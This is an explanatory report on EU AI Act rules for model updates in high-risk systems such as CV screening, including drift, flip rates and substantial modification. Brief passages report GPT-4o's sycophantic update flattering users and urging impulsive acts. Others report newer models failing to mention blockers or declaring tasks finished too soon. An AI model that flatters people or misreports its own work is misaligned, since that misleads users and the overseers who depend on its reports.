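# How changes to general-purpose AI models affect the high-risk systems built on them

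## Models, systems and the rules for high-risk uses

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. Some products built on these models do work that EU law treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or helping to diagnose patients. The company selling such a product often did not make the underlying model and has little control over later changes to it. If the model's developer updates, restricts or retires it, the product can start behaving differently even though the seller changed nothing.

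The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the law that deals most directly with how model changes affect high-risk systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose official short name is the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the 2026 Omnibus"), amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act has one set of rules for models and another for the products built around them, and most of the trouble with model changes arises where the two sets meet.

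### A model inside a product

For example, a vendor might sell employers a CV-screening tool without having trained its own language model. It pays to use a developer's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. When an applicant uploads a CV, the tool extracts the text, adds the job description and fixed instructions for scoring candidates, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns a score with reasons. The tool then checks the answer's format, applies a cut-off the vendor has chosen, and shows a recruiter a ranked list.

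Some months after launch, the vendor replaces the model with a newer version from the same developer. The instructions, the cut-off and the recruiter's screen stay the same. A version swap happens whenever the model inside a system is replaced with another version, whoever decides on it.

The Act calls the tool as a whole an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence the world around it. The model is one component of that system. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential parts of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves.

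It can be unclear whether a particular setting belongs to the model or the system, because the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" as such. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of a model are sparse and often derivative. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. On that view, the vendor's scoring instructions and cut-off belong to the system, while fine-tuning (further training on extra examples) changes the model because it alters the parameters. The proposal is not law, though it fits Recital 97.

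The distinction between models and systems has practical consequences. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the service. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban and the remedy both applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, where the disclosures could not affect it.

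### The companies in the chain

The developer that places the GPAI model on the EU market is the model provider. The vendor is the system provider, because it places the screening tool on the market under its own name. Calling the developer's model over an API does not make the vendor a provider of that model. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the tool under its authority.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A model developer that sells its own hiring product is both model provider and system provider. An employer that builds a screening tool on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name is both system provider and deployer. A company can also legally become the provider of a high-risk system after launch by putting its brand on the system or substantially modifying it.

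### How a system becomes high-risk

Under the Act, only systems can be high-risk. A GPAI model, however capable, can come under this classification only as part of a system. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Article 6(1) covers AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

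The 2026 Omnibus narrowed this route (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the requirements for AI have to come through the laws on those products.

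Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a system in one of these fields is not high-risk under Article 6(2) unless its specific use is listed.

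Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the system provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission interprets this fairly strictly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose will include them. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows the product ranking applicants. The Commission would also treat modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system, so splitting a tool into modules that each look harmless does not help either.

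The CV-screening tool is easy to classify as high-risk because Annex III explicitly lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, includes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a list of top candidates. That tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search is exempt under Article 6(3) because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal data looks very much like profiling.

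The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it seems unlikely to disagree with the guidelines about a tool that ranks CVs.

### Requirements and conformity assessment

A high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15: a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets these requirements.

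For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the system provider carries out this check itself, and no outsider has to examine the system before customers start using it. The vendor of a hiring tool verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

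Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Within Annex III, this applies to biometric systems, whose providers can avoid it only by applying the relevant official standards in full. For products in Section A of Annex I, the law governing the product sets the procedure. Software that reads scans for tumours, for example, will typically need a notified body's assessment under the rules on medical devices, and that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

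Self-assessment would be easier if vendors had detailed standards to work from. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management. The European standards bodies are still working on the rest. For now, a vendor must largely decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking CVs and which tests would demonstrate it.

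The European Commission stresses in its draft that the system has to conform when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The provider must keep monitoring the system afterwards. The system needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed.

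### Two sets of rules

Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, the rules for GPAI models apply because of what a model can do in general, whatever anyone later uses it for. A provider does not have to pass a conformity assessment before releasing a model.

| | GPAI models | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Chapter V, mainly Articles 53 and 55 | Chapter III |
| Trigger | General capability | Intended purpose, or role in a regulated product |
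| Who carries the duties | Model provider | Mostly the system provider, some the deployer |
| Main duties | Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content. Article 55: further duties for models with systemic risk | Articles 9 to 15, quality management, conformity assessment, monitoring after sale |
| Enforcement | European Commission, through its AI Office | National market surveillance authorities for most systems, the AI Office for some |
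| Start | 2 August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones, and their providers must also evaluate them and reduce large-scale dangers. By late November 2026 the Commission had begun using these rules to request further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

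The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The 2026 Omnibus postponed both dates because, according to its preamble, standards were late and national authorities and assessment bodies were slow to be set up. The delay covers the duties of system providers and deployers, as well as Article 25, which governs how responsibility passes from one company to another. From 2 December 2027, some deployers will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A public employer would have to complete one before using the screening tool and update it if relevant elements change during use, but most private employers would not.

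The developer of the model underlying the screening tool already answers to the Commission, but the vendor, whose product ranks the applicants, has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027.

High-risk systems already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect are treated differently. Under Article 111(2), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the Act applies to their operators only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". (The Commission's draft guidelines still use the previous cut-off, 2 August 2026.) Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that launches its tool in November 2027 and never changes the design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If it replaces the model in 2028, it has to consider whether that change brings the tool under the rules.

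The same swap exposes a weakness in the Act's structure. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes, among other things, that the risks of a system or model stay relatively stable over time. They consider this assumption workable for many conventional systems but brittle for AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision. But a version swap strains the assumption even for the screening tool, which is a very conventional AI product.

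Suppose the Annex III rules are in force and both companies have met all their obligations. The vendor's file contains a conformity assessment of the tool with the old model. The model provider's file documents the new model by itself, and if that model carries systemic risk, the tests behind the file concern large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks. Article 53 requires the model provider to give the vendor information about the model, but not to find out how a vendor's tool will rank nurses or warehouse staff with the new version. Unless the vendor tests again, neither file contains evidence about the tool with the new model, which the employer is now using to choose whom to interview.

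## How a model update changes the behaviour of a system

Retesting the screening tool is more than a formality, even though a newer model often does the job a little better on average. The vendor wrote the tool's instructions, chose its cut-off and built its software around one particular model, and a newer model can work badly with them even if it scores higher on every published test.

### What a model provider can change

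A new version is the easiest change to notice. The model provider releases a different model under a new name or date and eventually retires the old one. For business products built on commercial language models, this happens roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). Vendors that call a pinned version (a fixed, dated release) can choose when to switch, until the provider retires that version. Other vendors call a general name that always points to the latest release, so they are switched on the provider's schedule.

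A provider can also keep the name and change the model behind it. After training a language model on a large body of text, its developer shapes how it responds in a stage called post-training, partly by rewarding preferred kinds of answers. The developer can repeat this stage after launch. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update of this sort to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the name users saw, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

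OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. According to the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the behaviour never reached the API, so it would have affected recruiters who pasted CVs straight into ChatGPT but not a vendor calling GPT-4o from its own software.

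Providers also put software around the model. A safety filter blocks some requests or answers. A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the model receives before the user's text. A provider can rewrite either one within hours and without any training. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery before it completed the rollback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, listed both system prompts and training techniques as ways to correct the model.

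Filters often change together with the model. When OpenAI launched the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, it also introduced stricter safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company warned that these might constrain some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A customer who switched to either model got both changes at once and would struggle to tell their effects apart.

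Finally, the provider can change how it runs the model. It might compress the model by storing the parameters at lower numerical precision, which makes each answer cheaper to produce and each calculation slightly less exact. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to calculated probabilities. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Most CVs would get the same score as before, but a borderline one might get a different score.

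Providers often update a model without telling customers. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in a model's behaviour caused by the provider's unannounced updates. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that laboratories record the exact model version they validated and reassess performance after substantive updates. This is sensible advice, but a laboratory can reassess a model after an update only if it learns that the update has happened.

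(Customers can also change a model themselves by fine-tuning it, which raises separate legal questions.)

### From the model to the shortlist

The vendor will have refined its scoring instructions by trial and error on the old version of the model. The closest published test of how a new version affects scoring under the same instructions comes from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, a task much like grading a CV against a job description. They kept the prompts (the instructions given to the model) fixed, replaced one model version with the next in the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and compared the grades with human ones on two public test collections.

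One prompt in the study asks the model for a grade directly. With this prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. The other prompt has the model work through a rubric of questions about the passage. With the rubric, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first collection and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second. So the same update can lower one system's agreement with human graders and raise another's, even when both systems use the same model for the same task.

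One reason is that newer models may take instructions more literally. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a product of the researchers' own company that turns questions about business data into database queries. Tursio was built on GPT-4-32k and passed all of its tests with that model. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 tended to leave out steps that the older model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about something "over time". With prompts rewritten to spell out these steps, Tursio passed all of its tests on GPT-4.1.

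The comparison slightly favours the old model. Tursio's developers had adjusted the prompts until that model passed everything, so a replacement could only match it or do worse, and the test could not show anything the replacement did better. But every vendor that has tuned its prompts to one model is in the same position. Suppose the screening tool's instructions ask for "five years of continuous experience". The old model might have accepted a year of parental leave within that period, while the new one might interpret the phrase literally. The vendor would then reject applicants under a rule it had written months earlier but had never seen enforced.

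Ordinary software then has to read the model's answer. The screening tool expects a score in a fixed place and format. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes gave Tursio answers in the wrong format, or added remarks the software could not interpret, such as "could not find", which caused internal errors. An error message is a fairly good outcome, because somebody will probably look into it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined code changes in open-source applications whose models OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Of 180 changes that human coders confirmed as real migrations, 14 involved silent failures, in which the software caught the error and carried on. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

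A screening tool that records a missing score as zero would fail in much the same way, putting the affected applicants at the bottom of the list. Kim also found replacement models that rejected settings their predecessors had accepted, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A vendor that had turned down the randomness to make its scores repeatable could lose that option when it changed models. Few of the developers in Kim's sample seem to have checked for such effects. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that compare new behaviour with old). These are open-source projects, though, and companies that sell hiring software may well be more careful.

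If the tool receives the score intact, it compares it with the cut-off. Suppose the vendor set the cut-off at 70 because about a fifth of applicants scored above that with the old model. A new model that ranks everyone in the same order but scores them five points lower would shorten the shortlist, and a more generous one would lengthen it. Changes in strictness do happen. Yu and colleagues had a model diagnose cases that newer Gemini Flash versions graded wrongly after an earlier version had graded them correctly, and checked 50 of its diagnoses by hand. With the rubric prompt, a third of these errors came from the newer version scoring a marginally relevant passage as completely irrelevant.

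Other systems may depend on the score too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one vendor's software estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second vendor's ward alarm uses that estimate to set its thresholds, so that it sounds more readily for high-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A "high-risk" rating now covers a somewhat different group of people, and the alarm may perform worse even though its vendor has changed nothing. An employer that feeds screening scores into a separate interview-scheduling system could have the same problem.

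A model update might also cause the model to refuse some inputs. For example, a new safety filter might react to the CV of an applicant for a security job who lists penetration testing and exploit development. The model would then return a refusal instead of a score, and the outcome would depend on how the vendor's software handles a missing score. Because filters respond to particular subjects, the refusals would affect applicants in particular occupations and could leave the tool's overall figures almost unchanged.

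The recruiter using the tool has probably learned over some months where it goes wrong. Perhaps it used to underrate foreign degrees, so the recruiter reads those CVs in full. The new model might handle foreign degrees well but underrate career changers, whose CVs the recruiter has never needed to check. The tool would then make fewer mistakes, but more of them would affect applicants. Written explanations help only if somebody reads them. In 18% of the lost grades that Yu and colleagues examined under the rubric prompt, the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. A recruiter who read the explanation could catch such an error, but one who looked only at the top of a ranked list would not open that applicant's file.

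### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Sijie Yan and colleagues drew attention to negative flips in image classifiers in 2021 and proposed a training method that discourages them. Yuqing Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models the same year. The change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of cases, so the same change can result from few flips or many.

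Suppose the vendor runs both versions of the screening tool on 10,000 past applications whose correct judgements are known. The old version gets 9,000 right and the new version 9,200. The new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors (positive flips) but gets 300 applications wrong that the old version got right (negative flips), for a net gain of 200. Both versions judge 8,700 applications correctly and 500 incorrectly. The negative flip rate, usually defined as the share of the old version's correct judgements that the new version gets wrong, is 300 out of 9,000, or 3.3%.

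Now suppose 1,000 of the applicants belong to group B, which could be a sex, an ethnic group or an age band.

| Applicants | Correct with old version | Correct with new version |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9,000 (90.0%) | 9,200 (92.0%) |
| Group B (1,000) | 900 (90.0%) | 860 (86.0%) |
| Everyone else (9,000) | 8,100 (90.0%) | 8,340 (92.7%) |

The old version was equally accurate for both groups. The new version makes 140 wrong judgements about group B, up from 100, and 660 about everyone else, down from 900. At least 40 of the 300 negative flips must therefore have been in group B, and more if any of its members had positive flips. A vendor that looked only at the top row would conclude that the update was a clear improvement, which is true only for the nine in ten applicants outside group B.

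The vendor may be unable to fill in the table, because this requires knowing which decisions were correct, and an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The vendor can still compare the two versions' decisions without that information. If each decision is either to invite or to reject, the vendor would find 800 changed decisions but would not know that 500 of them were corrections.

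Flips on this scale are realistic. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite improved agreement with the human graders on both collections, but with the direct prompt, 5.7% of passages went from a correct grade to an incorrect one. The lowest figure they highlight is 2.3%, for the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. The figure for the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures add up only if the percentages are shares of all passages. In that case, GPT-5 mini would have wrongly graded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

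It would help a vendor to know in advance which cases an update will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of openly available models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 29 percentage points in all six, but there were still negative flips. On one set of programming problems, in each of the five updates they analysed most closely, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved.

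On multiple-choice questions, the flips tended to occur where the old model had been unsure, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in code, and no single signal worked everywhere. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates they discuss, because it also discarded some of the new model's corrections.

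Developers can reduce negative flips during training. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues presented MUSCLE, a method that trains a small add-on to keep a new model version consistent with its predecessor. It removed up to 40% of the negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2. A vendor that reaches its model through an API usually cannot attach such an add-on. It also cannot see the internal values that several of Sheng and Lu's signals require, so it has to find negative flips by running its own test cases.

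### Studies of drift between versions

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published what is still the best-known study of drift. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had fallen from 84% to 51%. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites that result to criticise a review that pooled studies of "GPT-4" in mental health care as though they had all tested the same unchanging model.

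The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the prime-number test showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, regardless of their skill at arithmetic. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version that included other numbers, where a model would score about 51% by giving nearly the same answer every time.

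This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it is much less reassuring to a vendor whose tool depends on the model's answers. The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks. The code itself may have been no worse, but any software that expected bare code would still have broken.

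A medical study shows more clearly how one kind of error can replace another. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used transcripts of calls to heart patients who had taken part in a clinical trial. The model had to determine, among other things, whether the patient had died, been in hospital or had surgery. They ran GPT-4 on the transcripts from one hospital on three dates and compared its answers with those of human specialists. Sensitivity is the share of real events the model caught, and specificity is the share of non-events it correctly identified.

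| GPT-4 tested in | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement in April 2025 was almost the same as at the start. But the share of real events that GPT-4 missed had more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false alarms had fallen from 9.2% to 2.5%. A trial that relied on the model to catch deaths and hospital stays would have become less safe, with almost no change in overall agreement. Shi and colleagues were promoting a specialised model of their own. GPT-4 also changed in several ways over those 19 months, and it is impossible to tell from the study which change was responsible.

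The most relevant evidence on hiring comes from Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They created pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Fourteen models were given the same prompt and each judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen.

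GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a yes answer for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and the 0.14-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, was not statistically significant. None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names. Gender gaps also varied between models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

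Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations. That may be too broad, because the early generation in their study consists of one model. However, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), another study of recruitment screening, cites a second author who also found bias patterns shifting in newer models. Even without a general trend, differences between one company's models are enough to cause the vendor a problem. If the vendor had measured the gap with GPT-3.5-turbo and added an instruction to counteract it, the same instruction could add to the existing bias of GPT-4o-mini after a swap to that model.

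The experiment's findings generalise only to a limited extent, because Gao and colleagues used American names and entry-level jobs and asked for one-word answers. They measured differences in treatment, not correctness, so their results cannot be converted into flip rates. A tool that removed names before scoring would prevent them from influencing the score, though other details in a CV can also hint at a person's background.

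Some studies have found little change. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 600 questions from China's medical licensing exam that they had earlier given to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and found that performance was stable. Stability is probably easiest to achieve on multiple-choice exams, since the model only has to pick a letter and there is no cut-off to miss. The total score can also stay stable when many individual answers change between right and wrong, as long as the changes cancel out.

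Newer models tend to be better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* compared openly available models on reports from several hospitals, and the most recent group had the highest average score. However, scores varied substantially among models released in the same period, and the study advises hospitals not to treat a recent release date as evidence of clinical performance, which is what a vendor does when it switches to a newer model without testing it.

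### What benchmarks cannot show

A model provider usually announces a new version with its scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. These results can be mixed, even when the tests cover more than capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (see "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

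For the screening tool, the equivalent would be a CV whose second page fails to load. The vendor could catch the problem if the model mentioned the missing page, but if the model scored the first page without mentioning it, the resulting low score would look like any other. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding product, substantially reduce the omissions. Other companies' products don't automatically get those instructions, so the vendor would have to notice the behaviour and write its own instructions.

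OpenAI measured this change and published the result, but customers can't count on a developer doing so. In 2025, OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong in GPT-4o. Early users can report some of what a developer doesn't measure or publish, but they may not be using the final product. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of tasks declared finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, their reviews described a slightly different model from the one customers received.

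Even complete and accurate benchmarks cover only the model, not the vendor's tool. No single score for GPT-5 mini could have predicted both the 20-point fall with one of Yu and colleagues' prompts and the 6-point rise with the other. Benchmarks also rarely report which cases flipped, and they have no group B, because the people affected depend on who applies for jobs with the vendor's customers.

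Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that the model provider test the base model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks, and that the company adapting it test the result in the setting where people will use it, with measures suited to that setting. Their proposal concerns customised models, but they count careful prompting as a light form of customisation, so it also applies to the screening tool. The tool's vendor would need to run real or realistic applications through the whole tool with both versions of the model and count the flips separately for each group. The test would also need enough applicants from each group. In a sample with 50 people from group B, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 86% is a difference of only two applicants, which the vendor could easily mistake for chance.

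## When a model change is a substantial modification of a high-risk system

Suppose the vendor tests the new model on enough past applications and finds, as in the worked example, that accuracy rises from 90% to 92% overall but falls from 90% to 86% for group B. Suppose also that the high-risk rules already apply and that the vendor assessed its tool with the old model. The vendor needs a new conformity assessment only if the version swap is a substantial modification. The Act defines this term in a single sentence, several parts of which can be read in more than one way.

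### The definition

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to an AI system after its provider has placed it on the market or put it into service. A change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

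After such a change, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if only current users keep using the system, so the vendor couldn't avoid the assessment by closing the tool to new employers. According to Recital 128, the modified system should count as a new AI system.

The recital is broader than Article 3(23) because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and not only changes that do affect it. Almost every change of model version would meet a "may affect" test, because nobody can rule out an effect before testing the new model. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the article's narrower wording should prevail. The recital's examples are still useful, because if a new operating system can raise the question of substantial modification, a new version of the component that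 scores the applicants surely can too.

(Whether the new version also counts as a new GPAI model is a separate question, with a separate test based largely on computing power.)

### Origins in product safety law

EU product law used the concept long before the AI Act. A manufacturer shows that a product is safe when it first sells it, but somebody may later alter the product so much that the original evidence no longer applies. The Commission's "Blue Guide", a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria, which CERRE sets out:

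- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Somebody makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

The Blue Guide has a similar test for software, which lets companies treat updates as maintenance as long as the updates do not affect compliance.

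Article 3(23) has no equivalent of the Blue Guide's criterion about hazard and risk. Read literally, the AI Act could therefore require a new assessment after a change that made a system safer, while the Blue Guide would not. But Recital 128 presents the Act's rule as consistent with the established notion of substantial modification in product law, which is a good reason to interpret the article with the Blue Guide's criteria in mind.

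The Blue Guide also limits how much work a new assessment involves. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. This rule could save most of the work for a vendor that redesigns the recruiter's screen. It would help less if the vendor switches to a new version of the model. The vendor could probably reuse its evidence on logging and on the recruiter's ability to override a score, but its tests of accuracy, robustness and bias all depended on the old model.

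The Blue Guide is not binding. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will make a similar definition legally binding for machines, but not for hiring software.

### Does a version swap fit the definition?

The argument that the vendor's swap is a substantial modification has four premises:

1. The model is part of the screening tool, so replacing the model changes the tool.
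2. The replacement happened after the vendor had placed the tool on the market.
3. The vendor did not foresee or plan the replacement in its initial conformity assessment.
4. The replacement affects the tool's compliance with the high-risk requirements.

The date of the swap is easy to establish, but a vendor could dispute the rest.

A vendor of a CV-screening tool would have a weak case for arguing that its system is unchanged when only the model on the developer's servers has changed. Recital 97 of the Act describes models as essential components of AI systems, and Annex IV requires the vendor's technical documentation to explain how it has used pre-trained tools from other companies. The model also does the screening, so an assessment that excluded it would not cover the tool's main function.

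It makes sense to treat a model change as "foreseen or planned" only if the assessment described the change and the limits within which the tool would still comply. Every vendor knows that it will eventually have to replace its model. If that general expectation were enough, the definition of substantial modification would hardly ever apply to software built on somebody else's model.

The Act's treatment of systems that continue to learn after launch supports this reading. Changes to such a system are exempt only if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. In the CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr mentions this exemption as one possible route for a version swap. It seems a poor fit, because Recital 128 describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, and a tool whose vendor installs a new model has not adapted itself. A vendor that wants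 to swap models without a new assessment would instead have to plan the swap beforehand and rely on the words "foreseen or planned".

**Changes the vendor did not choose.** Article 3(23) does not mention who made the change or why. Article 43(4) likewise attaches the duty to the system that has changed. An update that the model provider imposes can therefore be a substantial modification of the vendor's tool, even if the vendor objected to it or never heard about it. This may seem unfair to the vendor. But the applicants are affected in the same way whoever made the decision, and an exception for imposed changes would reward vendors for giving up control over which version they use. (Which company then has to answer to the regulator is a separate matter.)

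**Compliance and improvement.** The word "affects" is the most difficult part of the definition, and there are at least three ways to read it.

A change can affect compliance even if the system still complies afterwards. The purpose of a new assessment is to find out whether the changed system complies. On the narrowest reading, a change affects compliance only if the system no longer complies, so every system that needed a new assessment would be bound to fail it.

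On the broadest reading, any change in how well the system meets a requirement affects its compliance, even if the change is an improvement. The text allows this reading because "affects" is a neutral word. Article 15 also requires the vendor to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, so even a rise from 90% to 92% would make the declared figure wrong. But it would be strange to require a new conformity assessment because a tool had become more accurate than declared, when the vendor could simply correct the instructions.

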